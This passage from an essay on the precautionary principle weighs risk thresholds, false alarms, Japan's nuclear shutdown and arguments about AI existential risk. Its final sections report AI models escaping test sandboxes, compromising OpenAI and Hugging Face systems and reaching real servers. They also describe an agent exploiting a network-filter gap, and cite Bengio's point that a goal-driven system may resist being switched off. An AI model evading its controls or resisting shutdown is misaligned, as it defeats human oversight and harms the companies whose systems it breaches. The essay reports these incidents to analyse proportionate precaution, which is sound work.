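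Steel admits that a higher plausibility threshold does not answer the objection, because a precaution's side effects can pass a high threshold too. He also rejects the suggestion that only the danger under discussion should count. On that view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection need not consider the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm.

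His own answer is that the principle must be applied consistently, to precautions as well as to the threats they address. If a version of the principle calls for action against anything that might kill thousands of people, it cannot justify replacing nuclear plants with coal plants, because coal plants might also kill thousands. It can justify a higher sea wall around a nuclear plant, because the wall does not threaten lives on that scale. This saves the principle from paralysis, but it helps less in the cases that trouble Sunstein most, where every option, including doing nothing, threatens serious harm and someone still has to compare the harms.

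Manson objects to an extreme version that he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires a precaution if a catastrophe is even possible. Much like Pascal's critics, he replies that the precaution itself could always lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle also counts against taking it. The argument works, and resembles Hansson's test of alternative effects, but it defeats only versions without a plausibility threshold. Turner and Hartzell warn, however, that setting the threshold too high would exclude the uncertain threats for which people wanted a precautionary principle.

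### Trade-offs and unreliable probabilities

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent even when it ignores negligible risks. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) restates and extends his two results.

One result is that a simple version of the principle conflicts with the obvious idea that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible. The simple version is to prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and to be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose two drugs each kill one patient in 1,000, but the first cures most of the others and the second leaves most of them ill. By this rule, the drugs are equally good, even though the second is more likely to leave a patient ill. A defender can avoid this conflict by dropping the indifference clause and letting cure rates break the tie.

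The other result, which concerns a more careful version of the principle, is harder to avoid. This version says to reject an option if its chance of catastrophe is sufficiently higher than the alternative's, as long as neither chance is negligible and the catastrophes are equally bad. Peterson argues that this conflicts with the idea that better prospects in other respects can make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that this idea assumes people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary outcomes, which defenders of the principle may deny. Stewart proves that the contradiction follows from a much weaker assumption, that in at least one pair of options, the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

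The result is less damaging than the word "incoherent" suggests, because a ban on all such trades naturally conflicts with permitting one of them. But most people would permit at least one, such as when a patient chooses a riskier operation because it offers a full recovery, so the principle cannot be an absolute rule.

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The decision maker first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then chooses among those using a more cautious rule. In Sunstein's case of a harm with a chance between 1 and 5 percent, suppose a precaution breaks even at 3 percent. Taking the precaution and doing nothing both pass the first step, and the decision maker then takes the precaution under the more cautious rule.

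Carter and Peterson raise a puzzle about the threshold itself. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but they may be wrong. Multiplying this figure by the probability that it is correct gives a result below one in a billion, so doubts about the science would make the substance look safer, which is the opposite of precaution. Multiplying the probability that the substance is safe by the probability that the estimate is correct makes doubt count in favour of caution. But Carter and Peterson want a reason to prefer this calculation other than that it gives the desired answer. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen offered the burden of proof as a reason. Carter and Peterson reply that it settles who must provide the information, not how to combine it.

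Hopster defends multiplication, provided that the outcome is fixed and is already the worst realistic one. If the evidence for a two-metre rise in the North Sea this century proves shaky, a rise of that size becomes less credible. Elementary probability theory shows why both sides have a point. Let p be the estimated probability of harm, r the probability that the estimate is sound, and q the probability of harm if it is not. The overall probability is then:

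r × p + (1 − r) × q

Multiplying p by r leaves out the second term, as if a mistaken estimate guaranteed safety. This omission matters little in Hopster's case, where q is small. For the cancer risk, suppose the estimate is 90 percent likely to be sound and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is not. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the official figure. Doubt about an estimate therefore raises the probability of harm if q is larger than p and lowers it if q is smaller. Estimating q remains difficult because it is the probability of harm if the experts are wrong.

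There may also be cases that nobody can place on either side of the threshold. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that this happens with AI sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch would require proportionate precautions once the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland replies that any estimate of that chance has a large margin of error, because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence of consciousness in a machine. Nobody can confidently apply the principle to a system that they can't confidently place above or below the threshold.

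He recommends instead that developers avoid building systems with states that would feel good or bad if the systems were conscious. Researchers could look for such states without settling whether the systems are conscious, just as they can conclude from sharks' monochromatic vision that sharks do not experience colour.

McClelland's objection is strongest when the precaution is burdensome. The precautions he discusses are relatively light, and taking one needlessly does little harm, although he notes that the burdens could add up. His own proposal could be more burdensome, since he accepts that advanced AI might require the states he wants developers to avoid.

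### The record of precaution

Critics often claim that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner checked this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more), that the risk did not exist.

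Only four of the 88 cases were genuine false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks. The four false alarms, all American, were a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned, warning labels on saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign.

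The vaccination campaign shows that acting on a false alarm is not always a bad decision. A new flu strain resembling the deadly 1918 virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, one of whom died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million people had received one before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the campaign was worthwhile in purely financial terms as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 percent. The campaign also caused some deaths, which that figure leaves out. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have been the better precaution by Steel's efficiency test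 if it could have worked, but officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is more than their evidence supports. Their 88 cases came mostly from a few critics' lists, so the four false alarms among them don't show how often precautions fail. Their definition of a false alarm is also hard to satisfy, because science rarely produces high confidence that something is harmless. They put cases where a precaution creates a new risk, which are Sunstein's main concern, in a separate category. Tickner also co-edited the 1999 book that published the Wingspread Statement, so he is not a neutral judge.

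Failing to act can do far more harm than taking precautions. The European Environment Agency concluded from its case studies that millions of people had died because the world acted late on known hazards. The agency was looking for missed warnings, though, and only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

Japan shut down all its nuclear plants as a precaution within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident and replaced them largely with imported fossil fuels. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines the effects on electricity prices and deaths. Prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only about 15 percent in regions that had used little nuclear power. The study used these differences to estimate the effects of higher prices, based on monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014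 and allowing for seasonal patterns in each city and for nationwide changes. A 10 percent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 percent. Higher prices increased deaths at temperatures below freezing but had no significant effect at milder ones, as one would expect if people were heating their homes less.

They estimated about 320 extra deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of the population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country had the same climate and responded in the same way, which is a large assumption. The estimate also attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown, although oil prices peaked in the same period. However, it leaves out deaths from air pollution from the extra fossil fuels.

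Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. For the accident, they count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, a figure taken from a newspaper, and mention a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. Nearly all the deaths they attribute to the accident therefore came from another precaution, the evacuation. The comparison also does not show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the remaining plants could only prevent new accidents. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison.

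The break-even rule is a better test. If the shutdown caused 4,500 deaths in four years, and another accident like Fukushima would have caused about 1,360, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if it prevented more than three such accidents. Anyone defending the shutdown as a way to save lives would have to argue that a far deadlier accident was likely enough to make up the difference.

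## The charge against arguments about AI risk, and the replies

The worst outcome people fear from artificial intelligence is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. There are no past cases to help assess this risk, as there are for nuclear plant accidents. The usual argument for taking it seriously starts from future systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) points out that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend. He adds that a system pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. Critics reply that this is just-in-case reasoning, but they mean several different things by it.

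### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some critics see arguments about AI risk as a version of Pascal's wager, with human extinction as the infinite stake. In a finite version of the wager, known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A decision method that any stranger can exploit in this way is flawed.

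Some arguments about the future do take this form. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes people who reason that septillions of beings may live in the future, so even a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them outweighs everything else. Brennan replies that people cannot estimate such small chances, and that every action has equally remote consequences, such as delaying a stranger on his way home and so changing which child he conceives. Brennan also raises the optimizer's curse. People who pick the option with the highest estimated value tend to pick one they have overestimated, and the problem gets worse as the estimates get more speculative.

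People who work on AI safety mostly don't argue this way. When Brennan asked some of them how likely human extinction was in the next decade, they gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Brennan thinks these estimates are too high, partly because the people who take such jobs are the ones who reach alarming conclusions, and suggests perhaps 1 percent instead. Bengio makes the same reply, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He adds that the argument does not need infinite losses, since many finite losses would be unacceptable.

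Other groups give lower figures. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a trained forecaster with a strong record, put it at 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260. The bicycle helmet in the earlier example was worth wearing against a one-in-a-million risk, so none of these medians is too small to act on.

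A commenter on Brennan's essay, who works in AI safety, raised a narrower version of the charge, that the risk may be substantial but one person's influence on it is tiny. Suppose 10,000 people's careers together lower the risk from 5 to 4 percent. Each person then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, which for 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected lives. That chance is small only because many people share a substantial effect, as voters do in an election. The calculation assumes that their work lowers the risk at all, which would need a separate argument.

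Brennan also goes too far in the other direction, writing that we should heavily regulate any technology unless we know "for certain" that it won't cause extinction. Nobody knows this for certain about malaria vaccines, and Brennan gives them a Pascalian chance of causing disaster rather than no chance. The rule makes sense only if "certain" means that the danger falls below some plausibility threshold.

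### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

The reply to the Pascalian charge relies on these figures, which may be worth very little. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) are concerned with governments' use of forecasts, because governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom. They don't object to forecasting as research. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement.

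Car insurers can work from past cases, but forecasters of extinction from AI have none that are similar enough. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the substitutes people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. With asteroids, theory helps astronomers go beyond past cases. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such model exists.

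That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it accurately, and the second does too, except that he never reports less than 1 percent. With a minimum of ε, the number of forecasts needed to show that the second is worse grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. For a minimum of 1 percent, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and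 a trillion under the Brier score. Someone who reports one-in-a-million risks as 1 percent risks could therefore have an excellent record.

By the same formula, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough to detect a minimum of 10 percent under the logarithmic score. A habit of inflating small risks to 10 percent is therefore much easier to detect than one of inflating them to 1 percent. Accuracy about elections still wouldn't prove accuracy about AI, however.

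Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom.

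Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making an estimate. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a judgement about its probability, and people understand the word differently. Giving numbers at least shows where people disagree and how much a given event would change their minds. Governments also have to judge the chance that a war will turn nuclear, with hardly any past cases to go on.

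Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about how restrictions would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof is a reasonable principle about coercion, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk.

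The blogger Scott Alexander made a related point in 2023 against the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching, we couldn't put a reliable number on the danger, but we shouldn't conclude that there was none. The Rio Declaration guards against this error. Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit it, since they accept that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle and say that governments should do something about the risk.

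Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this into a case for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm from AI, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Bengio also doesn't think expert surveys alone should drive policy, and he trusts such surveys about as much as he trusts economists' long-term predictions.

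A rough calculation shows which decisions depend on the probability estimates. Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, and value each of the 8 billion people now alive at $1 million. The precaution is then worth $40 trillion at the surveyed researchers' 5 percent, and about $30 billion at a hundredth of the superforecasters' median. Compulsory safety testing would probably cost less than either sum, so both camps should want it if it removed about a tenth of the risk. A worldwide halt to AI development would probably cost far more than $30 billion and might cost less than $40 trillion. The disagreement about probabilities therefore matters a great deal for a halt, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the existing estimates cannot settle it.

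### What precaution gives up

Guarding against a danger can mean giving up too much, even when the danger is credible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes several critics who make this argument about AI. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warn that applying the precautionary principle to AI would hold back innovation, economic growth and social progress. The law professor John McGinnis says that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk, and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, has argued more generally that a society that bases policy on hypothetical worst cases will miss out on the best outcomes.

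These critics are right to count the losses, since ignoring them is half of the just-in-case fallacy. But McGinnis compares the size of the benefits with how many experts agree about the danger, when a fair comparison needs the size and probability of both. Postponing regulation until we know more also makes sense only if that knowledge arrives before the harm.

Sunstein accepts much of the critics' case. He writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. If some use of AI cost $500 million and brought benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities. He thinks this reasoning fails when the costs could be anything from zero to human extinction and the benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars. He also doubts that anyone has a basis for saying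 whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent.

He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If we end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." McGinnis would deny that waiting is imprudent, so the conclusion does not settle their disagreement. The ending is also surprisingly relaxed for an essay that warns that a society could ruin itself by guarding against every possible catastrophe. Its attitude suits measures that a society could recover from if they proved unnecessary, but a permanent ban on advanced AI might not be one of them.

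### Two arguments close to the fallacy

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben constructs a Pascalian argument against AI and then one in favour of it. The argument against AI starts from the premise that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. Human extinction would be an infinite loss, and AI has a plausible chance of causing it, so the risks of creating AI outweigh any benefits. The word "plausible" excludes scenarios such as the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, creating a black hole and destroying the Earth. Once a risk is plausible, though, its probability no longer matters, as in Cheney's one percent doctrine.

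Leben then points out that humanity might also go extinct because it did not create AI, if some other threat could be dealt with only by a superintelligent system. He thinks this is plausible too, so the infinite losses cancel out and the ordinary benefits decide the matter in favour of AI. His reply counters the argument against creating AI, as Hansson's test of alternative effects does. But it doesn't show that the losses cancel, because infinity minus infinity is undefined, and finite losses of the same size cancel only if they are equally probable. If creating AI carried a 5 percent chance of extinction and never creating it carried a 1 percent chance, the difference would be 320 million expected deaths among people now alive.

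He also leaves out the option of creating AI later. His example of a threat that might require superintelligence is the heat death of the universe, taken from an Isaac Asimov story, and that is far enough away to leave plenty of time for safety research.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI. They write in their abstract that the probability of extinction is unknown but "non-zero", and that states must mitigate the risk because the harm would be so large. On its own, this is a mere possibility argument. Physicists did not declare the collider disaster utterly impossible either, but that hardly gave states a duty to prevent it.

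The body of the article makes a better case. It describes how people might lose control of an AI system, and it cites an international tribunal that applied the duty of precaution where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". The collider would not meet that plausibility threshold. Druzin and colleagues infer from the level of alarm among leading experts that AI does. This alarm is some evidence, but an account of how the harm would happen is better evidence, and they would have done better to rely on the account they give.

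Their treatment of cost is weaker. They hold that international law requires precautions to be cost-effective but does not require weighing their costs against their benefits. A cost-effective precaution reaches a given level of safety at the lowest cost, but without weighing costs against benefits, nothing limits how much safety to demand. They also propose keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible adverse effects, including any existential threat. Few complex products could meet that standard, and they concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support. A duty to assess the danger and share information about it is much easier to defend. In 2001 the same tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant, and doing so costs very little.

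### Arguments against slowing down

"AI could cure disease, so we must not slow it down" is a mere possibility argument for going ahead, and it is stronger with numbers in place of "could". About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths, an enormous loss if the precaution were useless. But the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, which is 6 million divided by 8 billion. Bengio makes much the same point without the arithmetic when he suggests finding the cure for cancer a bit later and using the time to control the risks.

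A delay might not lower the risk by even that much, and medicine might not need the most capable general systems. If specialised tools could find the same cures, slowing the general systems would cause fewer deaths, which is the point of Hansson's test of alternative causes.

The argument "If we pause, a rival wins" has a better-supported premise, since rivals certainly exist. Its proponents usually omit how much of a lead a pause would use up. A company six months ahead of its competitors loses little by stopping for two weeks but could lose its whole lead by stopping for a year. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one company or country than against a short one.

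It also covers only one way to lose. Bengio, who worries about autocratic governments gaining the upper hand, calls the competition between the United States and China a tragic dilemma. But a system that escaped human control would not stop at a border, so both sides could lose a race. China's government fears American AI too, and a pause might make it easier to agree on limits, or it might let China catch up. A joint pause would avoid that problem if each side could check that the other was complying. Bengio admits that checking is difficult because software is easy to hide, and he suggests building controls into the advanced chips that training requires. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

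### The incidents of 2026 and a limited pause

Druzin and colleagues report that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, dismissed "machines run amok" as a scenario with "no basis in reality" during the 2024 debate over a Californian AI safety bill. That claim became much harder to defend in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests of its models' hacking abilities, run with reduced safeguards, in which the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

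According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had got out of their test environments because of faulty network settings. The models reached real servers, and a malicious software package ended up in a public code library. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

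On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on an information-retrieval task used a gap in the network filtering to reach a public chatbot. The agent's training already penalised such escapes. An automated monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

To decide whether a threat was credible, Hopster asked, among other things, whether anything similar had happened before. AI systems have now evaded their developers' controls, and they did so during ordinary tasks. These incidents make a loss of control much more than a bare possibility. They are much weaker evidence for a risk of extinction, which would require systems that people could not stop and that had some reason to do vastly more harm. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent and someone who put it at 0.38 percent could both have expected incidents like these. Three escapes in 141,000 runs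 is about one in 47,000, but that rate belongs to particular models in faulty test environments, and nobody knows how to turn it into a probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's response to the September escape is a good example of a limited precaution. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The pause also covered the use of those models with tools, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports, but ChatGPT and the company's public programming interface kept running. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had halted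 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August.

The September pause does well on proportionality. It responded to an actual failure, applied to the systems involved, and lasted eleven days, so the company would have lost little if the danger had turned out to be minor. Permanent safeguards can be more burdensome. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs. If that applied to all of a company's computing, the monitoring would use about two months' worth every year.

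But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and it had competitors to consider. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on frontier models, the most capable ones. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on developers without requiring them to prove that nothing could go wrong.
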